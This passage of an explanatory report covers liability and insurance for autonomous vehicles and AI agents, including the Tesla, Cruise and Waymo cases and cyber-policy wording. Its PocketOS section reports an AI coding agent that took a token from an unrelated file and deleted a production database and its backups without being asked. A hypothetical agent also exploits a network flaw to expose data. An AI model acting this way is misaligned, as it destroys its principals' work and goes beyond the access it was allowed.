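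Tesla's manual said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was for fully attentive drivers on highways and limited-access roads. McGee was plainly not fully attentive. The plaintiffs argued that the road was not one of the permitted types either, and that Tesla had let drivers switch Autosteer on there anyway. In 2017, the US National Transportation Safety Board had recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla had written down a limit on where Autosteer should be used but, as with Knight Capital's $2 million account limit, nothing enforced it.

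Tesla replied that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and that he had accepted responsibility. It argued that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash.

The two sides also disputed what happened to the crash data. Within about three minutes of the impact, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" containing video and sensor data and then deleted its own copy. The plaintiffs said Tesla told them for years that it could not find this data. The police had kept the car's Autopilot computer, and in 2024 the plaintiffs' forensic expert had its memory chips copied. With help from a hacker known as greentheonly, the expert found traces of the deleted file and evidence that Tesla's servers had received it. Tesla then found its copy. Its lawyers told the jury that the company had handled the data clumsily but had not hidden it.

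The plaintiffs said the recovered data showed that the software had detected the parked vehicle and the end of the road but had not warned McGee. They said it also showed that Tesla's own map data marked the area as one where Autosteer should be restricted. If so, Tesla could not easily argue that it had no practical way to enforce the limit in its manual.

On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, so Tesla's share was

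0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had said after the trial that it would appeal.

The jury gave no reasons, so nobody can tell how much the recovered data affected the verdict. The manual, McGee's testimony and the evidence about the accelerator would have been available without it. The data probably mattered more to the punitive damages, which in Florida require at least gross negligence, because it concerned what Tesla's software had detected and what its maps contained.

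### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had permission to run driverless cars in San Francisco day and night, at up to 35 mph, except in conditions such as heavy fog and heavy rain. On the evening of 2 October 2023, one of its cars was driving within those limits when a human driver hit a woman and threw her into its path. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

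Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. Pulling out of traffic is sensible after a side collision, so an auditor who compared the car's movements only with the software's classification might have concluded that the car behaved correctly, even though the video showed that it had not.

Cruise held that video, and around 100 of its employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. What it then disclosed varied:

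| Recipient | What Cruise provided |
|---|---|
| Journalists | A video that ended before the dragging |
| State and federal regulators, in meetings | A video played over an internet connection that sometimes failed, with no spoken mention of the dragging |
| The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in writing | A crash report that left out the dragging |

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that its meeting with Cruise covered only events up to the car's first stop, and that it learned of the second movement from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. The company gave the DMV a full copy on 13 October. Eleven days later, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the company's cars were not safe for public use and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

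The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, interviewed 88 current and former employees and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive them. The car's sensors had recorded the crash in detail, but the investigators had to rely on memories and messages to work out what officials had seen on a screen the next day.

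| Settlement | Amount |
|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission, June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | $1.5 million |
| US Department of Justice, November 2024 | $500,000 |
| The injured woman | Reportedly $8 million to $12 million |

Cruise admitted in a deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. The three official penalties totalled about $2.1 million, which was small compared with the loss of its permits. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

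The Cruise case is mainly about incomplete disclosure. The car had recorded the dragging and the company knew about it, so a better recorder would not have prevented the problem. Cruise could have avoided the argument over the meetings by sending each regulator the complete file and keeping a receipt.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Applicants for a California permit have to identify their vehicles' operational design domain and describe commonly occurring restricted conditions, according to a California DMV release. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), filed in August, covers freeways and all other road types, all speed limits, all hours, and all weather except widespread snow or ice on the road, but does not mention construction zones.

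These had already caused trouble by then. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it sent to NHTSA in June, describes six events in Phoenix, and The Washington Times (2026) reports the seven cars that followed in the San Francisco Bay Area:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, Waymo cars drive past ramp-closure signs into construction zones |
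| 18 May | Seven cars drive between lane-closure cones in the Bay Area |
| May | Waymo pauses freeway rides |
| June | Waymo recalls 3,871 vehicles for a software fix |
| Late July | Freeway rides begin to return |
| 5 November | Three cars enter an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280 |
| 11 November | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways |

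In June, Waymo attributed the fault to software that was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" or did not recognise the construction zone. In the first case, a car might detect the cones and still drive between them because its software ranked another danger higher. The two problems could look the same from the roadside, so an auditor would need the car's internal record to tell them apart.

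In its November statement, reported at length in *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the DMV called Waymo's freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". A DMV spokesperson told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the new incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective measures, and that the encounter with the police had also contributed to the order. The department therefore relied on a pattern that had continued after an attempted fix. It did not need an injury or a crash to act, and Waymo says there were none.

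The DMV could learn of the second incident from sources other than Waymo. Highway Patrol officers were there, and footage showed one of them swerving in front of the car to slow it down. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the clip circulated widely before the order became public on 17 November. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

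Driving into the closure is hard to defend whether or not it was inside the cars' declared domain. Waymo's statement covers road types and areas "accessible for ride-hailing and goods delivery", and a closed lane is arguably not accessible to any taxi. But Waymo also states that the system is designed to be capable of reaching a "minimal risk condition", such as a safe stop, if it meets conditions outside its operating limits. So the cars should have handled the closure if it was inside the domain, or recognised that it was outside and stopped safely. The DMV seems to treat the closure as inside the domain, because it wants evidence that the cars can respond to construction zones and other situations "within their operational design domain".

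Waymo also reserves the right to change its cars' operating limits from day to day, for example around certain road features, so the public statement gives only the widest limits. An investigator would also need the settings in force on 5 November to find out whether Waymo had told its cars to avoid that stretch of road.

Waymo reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or worse (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautions that the software has changed since the cars drove many of those miles.

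The crash figures are consistent with the DMV's finding because they leave out cars that enter a closure without hitting anyone. Suppose Waymo's cars had encountered 100 closures and entered three. A 3% failure rate would alarm people working behind the cones, but it would barely affect a rate per million miles. The number of closures the cars encountered and correctly avoided would be more useful, but the published incident reports do not include it.

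Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets, although it continues to test there with specialists at the wheel. Days later, it filed two more federal recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police used hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One of the recalls still had no fix on 30 November. The DMV has given no date for lifting the ban.

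### Did the specification or the record decide?

| Case | Was the system within its declared limits? | Who held the main record? | What the result turned on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla (driver assistance) | No, as the driver was not attentive, and the type of road was disputed | Tesla, with traces on a computer the police had kept | The system's design and warnings, and the driver's conduct |
| Cruise (driverless) | Yes | Cruise | What the company left out, and whether its cars were safe |
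| Waymo (driverless) | Probably, as the declaration did not exclude closures | Waymo, with police and video evidence of one incident | Repeated behaviour after a failed fix |

Comparing the vehicle's actions with its declared limits was not enough to decide any of these cases. The record mattered most in the Cruise case, because the facts of the crash were fairly clear once officials had the whole video. In the Waymo case, there was little dispute that the cars had entered the closure, and the regulator judged them against a general standard of public safety, which the company's declaration could not narrow.

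Benavides depended on both the limit in the manual and the recovered data. The limit strengthened the plaintiffs' argument that Tesla knew where the system should not run, and the data added evidence that the car could have applied that limit itself. The limit also counted against McGee, who had ignored the instruction to pay attention. The jury assigned two-thirds of the fault to him as the driver and the rest to Tesla, but a jury could not divide fault this way if the car had no driver.

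If Tesla's cars had automatically sent an outside party a hash of each collision snapshot, the plaintiffs could have proved early on that the file existed, though they would still have needed a court order to get it. A written rule that Waymo's cars must never enter a lane closed by signs or cones would have made the Burlingame incident an obvious violation, but it might not have changed the result, since the DMV acted within six days without one. A precise rule is more useful to someone who, unlike the DMV, can't withdraw a company's permit, such as an injured road worker.

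### How typical are these cases?

Benavides is unusual even among claims against Tesla. In 2023, two California juries found for the company in cases that blamed Autopilot for crashes, one of them fatal. In April 2024, Tesla settled a case over the death of Walter Huang just before trial for an undisclosed sum. When a case settles privately, outsiders usually cannot learn which records influenced the settlement, or whether any were missing. Claims in which the data quickly cleared the manufacturer are also less likely to become well known.

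The Cruise and Waymo cases come from a state that requires permits for driverless cars and can restrict them quickly. Where regulators lack that power, the same incidents might lead only to a recall or a private claim. Cruise, Waymo and Tesla also all had cars that recorded a lot of data and opponents with the means to pursue them. A person with a dented car could not afford the forensic experts and lawyers that the Benavides plaintiffs paid for in a case that took years to reach trial.

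The cases show that a company can hold decisive data while its opponents believe there is none, and that regulators can receive an account that omits the worst part. They give no indication of how often either happens, because an omission that nobody discovers never becomes a public case. The Tesla data, for example, might have stayed out of court if the police had not kept the car's computer.

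## How does an insurance claim turn on the specification?

An insurer that covers the refund agent may read the agent's specification before selling the policy and again after a loss. A strict rule can lower the premium and later give the insurer a reason to refuse the claim.

### From the application to the recovery

| Stage | How the refund rule matters |
|---|---|
| Application | The retailer describes what the agent may do and who checks it |
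| Pricing | The insurer uses the limits to estimate how large a loss could be |
| Policy conditions | The insurer may require the retailer to keep the limits in place and report changes |
| Claim | Both sides compare the agent's log with the rule and the policy |
| Recovery | After paying, the insurer may pursue whoever was at fault, such as the agent's supplier |

An *exclusion* removes a type of loss from the cover. A *warranty* is the customer's promise that something is true or will stay true, for example that a manager approves every refund above £100. A *condition* is something the customer must do, such as report a loss promptly. If it is a *condition precedent*, the insurer does not have to pay until the customer has done it.

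Suppose the retailer writes on its application that the payment tool blocks any refund over £200. In fact, only the agent's prompt contains the limit, and the agent wrongly pays out £90,000 in one weekend. Under Britain's Insurance Act 2015, the result depends on what the insurer would have done with a correct answer. If it would have charged £5,000 instead of £4,000, it can reduce the claim in proportion:

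£90,000 × 4,000/5,000 = £72,000

If the insurer would never have insured the retailer had it known the right answer, it can refuse the claim but must return the premium. If the retailer gave the wrong answer deliberately or recklessly, the insurer can refuse the claim and keep the premium.

Under the Act, a breach of warranty also only suspends the cover until the customer puts it right. Suppose the retailer warrants that managers approve every refund above £100, but an engineer switches the approval step off from 3 to 9 March. The cover resumes on 10 March. The insurer may still have to pay for a loss on 6 March if the retailer can show that the missing approvals could not have made that loss more likely, for example because a fraudster collected forty refunds of £30, each below the £100 threshold.

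American customers may be treated more harshly. Zorz (2026) reports in *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* that underwriters now ask AI companies for documents such as bias-testing records and protocols for human oversight. David Halbreich, a lawyer Zorz interviewed, explains that an insurer can treat statements in these documents as warranties and use them to deny a claim. It would therefore be risky to write "A person approves every external email" on an application form. The narrower version that Zhao recommends for audits would be safer here too.

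The policy's terms determine whether the retailer or the insurer wants to prove a violation. If the policy covers refunds that broke the agent's rules, as in the earlier examples, the retailer needs to show a violation to claim. If the retailer has warranted that the agent will follow its rules, the retailer needs to show compliance. A policy with both terms would be nearly worthless, because the violation that triggered the payment would also suspend the cover.

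How much the insurer can recover from third parties depends on the retailer's other contracts. Beazley's *Insured Policy Schedule* (2026), a cyber policy sold to a small British sports association, gives the insurer the customer's rights against third parties once it has paid. The customer must not damage those rights after a loss, but if it gave them up in a written contract before the loss, the insurer loses them too. So an insurer that paid the retailer £72,000 could generally recover no more than £6,000 from a supplier whose contract capped its liability at that amount.

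### When there is no intruder

Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) reports that most cyber policies are written for a particular security event, such as an outsider breaking in or an employee stealing data. The main difficulty is that an agent can cause a loss without such an event, by using access its owner deliberately gave it. In one hypothetical case, a company lets an agent into its network to fix security flaws, but the agent exploits a flaw, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) expects coverage in such a case to depend on how the policy defines terms like "unauthorised access", and not simply on whether autonomous software was involved.

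Beazley's policy shows how much those definitions leave open to interpretation. It covers a "Security Breach", which includes a failure of computer security to prevent unauthorised access or use. The policy defines unauthorised access or use as access or use by an unauthorised person, or use of the computer systems "in an unauthorised manner". The agent isn't a person, and its owner gave it access, so only the last phrase could apply.

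The specification is then the best evidence of what was authorised. If the retailer had written that the refund agent must never open personnel files, and the agent opened them and emailed them to a customer, the retailer could argue that this was use in an unauthorised manner. Without the written rule, the retailer would have to argue that the agent was obviously not allowed to open the files.

The insurer could reply that no computer security failed, because the agent had a valid password and a sentence in a prompt is not a security measure. That argument is stronger if the rule existed only in the prompt than if the retailer had set an access control that the agent bypassed. Most disputes under this policy go to private arbitration in London, so other customers may never learn how arbitrators decide this question.

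The policy would not cover the £240 refund under either reading. It excludes the loss or transfer of the policyholder's own money, and discounts and other benefits worth more than the policyholder expected to give. Its optional section on electronic crime makes an exception for some frauds, but the association did not buy that section. The retailer would need a clause written specially for refunds that broke the agent's rules.

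### How Beazley, QBE and MSIG have responded

Until recently, most policies did not mention AI and covered some AI losses because nothing excluded them. The law firm Fenwick says this arrangement, known as "silent AI", is rapidly ending. Insurers are replacing it with explicit wording, although much of it is still written as if an attack caused the loss.

MSIG's response is the least specific. Ryan Kratz, its head of cyber for North America, told Reuters that insurers will have to keep reviewing their policy language as AI becomes able to carry out attacks by itself.

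QBE says losses remain covered if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Its global head of cyber, Serene Davis, called AI a "risk amplifier" rather than a fundamentally new cyber risk. This position helps a company whose attacker uses AI, but it does little for one whose own agent misuses a valid password. Coalition (2024), another cyber insurer, had already widened its definition of a security failure to include failures caused by AI, but that leaves the same gap when an agent causes a loss without a security failure.

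On 17 September 2026, Beazley confirmed that its cyber and technology policies cover AI-driven attacks, according to Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026). Rosanes (2026), in *What Beazley's AI cyber endorsement does and doesn't cover*, objected that this left open what happens when the customer's own AI causes the loss. Eight days later, Beazley announced two additions for that situation, Insurance Journal reports. One covers companies that suspend a malfunctioning AI system before it does serious harm, and the other covers regulatory investigations and fines that follow unintentional misuse of AI.

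The sports association's policy also paid for some voluntary shutdowns, but only with Beazley's prior consent and only to limit the damage from unauthorised use or malicious code. The new cover appears not to require an attacker, but it could still lead to arguments about what counts as a malfunction. If the refund agent began approving twice as many borderline claims, the retailer might shut it down, and Beazley might say that the agent was working as designed. A specification with a stated approval range would help settle the dispute.

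Some of the new wording restricts cover. Life Insurance International, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that QBE and Beazley have drafted tighter limits for certain AI-related claims. QBE has set lower ceilings on payments for "LLM jacking", in which criminals break into a company's language models and use them at its expense. Salangsang (2026) warns in an opinion article, *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, that a company with $5 million of cyber cover may find that only $500,000 of it applies to AI.

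### What happened at PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes how an AI agent deleted the company's main database on a Friday afternoon in April 2026. The AI Incident Database gives the date as 24 April. By Crane's account:

1. The agent, a coding tool called Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test version of the system.
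2. It found that its credentials did not match, and decided to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. It found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but the token also allowed deletions.
4. It sent one request, and within nine seconds the live database and its backups were gone. The newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old.

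Rental firms opened on Saturday without records of the customers arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway later recovered the data. Its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab says in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer got everything back, and Tom's Hardware quotes a 27 April post in which Crane confirms the recovery. Salangsang's August article describes the backups as lost and does not mention the recovery. A claim would therefore be for a few days of disruption and emergency work, not the permanent loss of three months of bookings.

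Whether the agent had permission depends on where an investigator looks:

- **Railway's system** accepted the request as authenticated, because the token gave access to the whole account.
- **The token's purpose** was to manage web addresses. Crane says PocketOS did not know that it could delete anything else.
- **The agent's instructions**, as the agent quoted them afterwards, banned "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them.

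Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and a request to Railway is not a git command, so on a literal reading the agent did not break the rule. But the rule's purpose was surely to prevent irreversible damage, and nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. PocketOS would be in a stronger position if it had written "never delete stored data without approval".

The agent also wrote what Crane calls a confession, listing the rules it had violated. An insurer should give this little weight, because a model can write a plausible explanation afterwards that doesn't match what caused the action. Railway's record of the request is better evidence of what the agent did.

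### Which policy would have paid for the deletion?

AI losses may not fit neatly into one category of risk, according to a report from the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) notes that the report describes four types of AI loss but doesn't specify which policy pays for each. Crane doesn't mention insurance, so the following comparison applies the wording of other companies' policies to his facts. It also ignores a clause in the Beazley policy that excludes claims under American law.

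| Cover | PocketOS's best argument | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber: lost income and extra costs | Nobody at PocketOS intended or planned the interruption | The database ran on Railway's computers |
| Cyber: data recovery | The agent used PocketOS's systems in an unauthorised manner | The policy requires a security breach, and covers only data on the customer's own or leased systems |
| Cyber: claims by customers | The policy counts the loss of personal information as a data breach | Railway soon restored the information |
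| Professional liability | The booking service failed to perform as intended | It pays for customers' claims, not PocketOS's own losses |
| AI-specific | The agent itself caused the loss | The policy may cover only certain kinds of error |

The Beazley policy covers unplanned interruptions of the customer's own systems separately from security breaches, so PocketOS might be able to claim for lost income without a breach. But that section excludes interruptions of other companies' systems. PocketOS could turn to another section, which covers unplanned interruptions at a supplier but has a smaller limit of £100,000. The insurer would reply that Railway's computers had kept running and had carried out the request. Any payment would begin only after eight hours, and PocketOS may have lost little income, since some customers were still paying their subscriptions.

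Professional liability insurance for technology companies is a better match for the rental firms' losses. According to the law firm Buchalter (2026), it covers claims that a company made mistakes in providing a technology service or that its product did not perform as intended. It often covers breach of contract too. The rental firms would need to show what PocketOS had promised them, but not that the agent had broken its own rules. The insurer could then try to recover its payment from Railway or the maker of Cursor, subject to any limits in their contracts.

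Any payout from AI-specific insurance would depend heavily on the policy's wording. Beazley's new shutdown cover might pay if PocketOS suspended its other agents while it investigated, but it would not obviously pay for the deletion. A policy that insured an average error rate might pay nothing, because one disastrous action in 10,000 would hardly change the average.

### Guarantees, certificates and exclusions

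Munich Re's aiSure is among the products that Reuters lists as covering risks such as a model's underperformance. Cover of this kind compares the model with a threshold agreed in advance. Suppose a supplier guarantees that its refund agent will wrongly approve no more than 2% of requests in a quarter, and the insurer agrees to pay £60 for each error above that rate. These terms are invented. The agent handles 50,000 requests, and reviewers find 31 errors in a random sample of 1,000, or 3.1%. The payment is

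(0.031 − 0.02) × 50,000 × £60 = £33,000

The parties must agree on what counts as a wrong approval, which is hard when the returns policy is vague. Nobody has to prove that the supplier was careless or find out why a request went wrong.

They also have to decide how to treat sampling error. With 31 errors in 1,000, the true rate could plausibly be from 2.0% to 4.2%, so an exact count might justify a payment of less than £1,000 or as much as £65,000. A sample of 10,000 with the same error rate would narrow the range to between about £23,000 and £43,000, but someone would have to pay for the extra review.

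AIUC-1, a standard from the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, links insurance to certification. Fortune (2025) described a plan in which auditors would test agents by trying to make them invent answers, leak data or act dangerously. The company would then offer insurance priced according to how safe each agent was. This would give developers a reason to improve their agents before anyone suffers a loss, and customers would get an independent assessment of the agent along with the policy.

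As evidence in a claim, a certificate can show that the refund agent passed its tests in January, but not whether a particular payment in March was within the agent's rules. If the retailer changed the model in February, the insurer might also argue that it never covered the new version, unless the policy stated which changes need a new test.

Insurers avoid most of these measurements when they exclude AI losses from the cover. Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafts standard wording for American insurers, produced three exclusion forms for general liability policies: CG 40 47, CG 40 48 and CG 35 08. They took effect in January 2026, according to *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge* (Lerner, 2026). CG 40 47 excludes claims for injury, property damage and advertising harm caused by generative AI, according to Salangsang. The website Agent Liability EU says the forms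 are optional, so a customer has to check which ones its insurer has attached.

Under these forms, coverage depends little on whether the agent followed its specification. If an agent wrote faulty instructions for a heater and somebody was burned, the insurer would need to show only that generative AI caused the injury to deny the claim. The company could still use the log to keep its cover by proving that an employee wrote the instructions. For PocketOS, the forms would probably have changed little, since general liability policies seldom treat lost data as property damage. A broader exclusion would have mattered more, and Salangsang reports that large insurers have sought approval to exclude every claim involving AI from some professional liability policies.

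The performance guarantee would suit the retailer best for frequent small errors, which reviewers can count. The retailer would also need cover for a single large loss, with the forbidden actions written out. Certification could lower the price of the guarantee and the cover, but it cannot replace either.

### Why motor insurers want the driving data

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim first, so the victim doesn't have to wait while companies argue about the software. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, which could be the company that answers for the vehicle under Britain's authorisation scheme.

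If the insurer of the car that hit a lorry in fog on the motorway pays the lorry driver £300,000, it generally has two years from the settlement to bring its own claim against the manufacturer. To win, the insurer would have to show that the manufacturer was legally responsible, and the manufacturer may hold the recorder entries needed to show this.

The insurer may also need the data to work out what it owes its own customer. Under the Act, the insurer is not liable to the person in charge of the car if the accident happened entirely because that person negligently let the car drive itself when it was not appropriate. The car's declared weather limits would be important evidence of what was appropriate. An insurer can also exclude or limit cover if the insured person made forbidden software changes or failed to install an update they knew, or should have known, was safety-critical. Doing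 so requires a record of the software version.

In 2022, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission recommended that companies keep the relevant data for 39 months and give insurers what they need to decide claims fairly. That period covers the usual three-year deadline for injury claims plus three months.

Manufacturers object to wide access for several reasons. Location records reveal where people live, work and worship, and keeping them for years puts that information at risk even if the car never crashes. Detailed sensor data could expose trade secrets. Storage costs money, and every connection to the car gives hackers another possible way in. Manufacturers may also fear that an insurer, as a likely opponent in court, will search the data for faults unrelated to the accident.

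These are good reasons to refuse insurers a continuous feed from every car, but weaker reasons to withhold a short, fixed set of data after a collision. Withholding that data leaves the company that may have to repay the insurer in control of the evidence. The Tesla case showed how long an opponent can go without such data. An independent custodian could hold the records and release only the entries for the accident, although somebody would have to pay for this and settle disputes about what to release.

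### Pricing with hardly any claims

Insurers normally set prices from past losses, but Reuters reports that they have little loss data for AI agents. Companies are adopting AI faster than that data can accumulate, according to Business Quarter's *Beazley expands cyber cover for AI failures* (2026). Salangsang points out that it took about a decade of claims to settle what the first cyber policies meant.

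Suppose an insurer has covered 100 refund agents for three years and paid no claims. By the 3/n rule, the annual chance of a claim could still be as high as 3/300, or 1%. If a typical loss were £90,000, the expected cost per customer could be anywhere from almost nothing to £900 a year. This range holds only if the agents are independent and next year's models behave like the old ones. If all 100 agents use the same model, one bad update could produce 100 claims in a week. Salangsang cites an executive at the insurance broker Aon who thinks the industry could absorb a single loss of $400 million, but not 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's error.

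An insurer can spend little of a cheap policy's premium on studying the customer's agent instead. The sports association pays £124 plus tax for up to £500,000 of cyber cover, and that premium would not buy an hour or two of an expert's time. For larger customers, a specification can partly make up for the missing claims history. If the retailer's agent can pay at most 500 refunds a day, of up to £200 each, it can lose at most £100,000 a day. An insurer can use that figure before anyone has made a claim, provided the payment system enforces both limits and the agent has no other way to send money.
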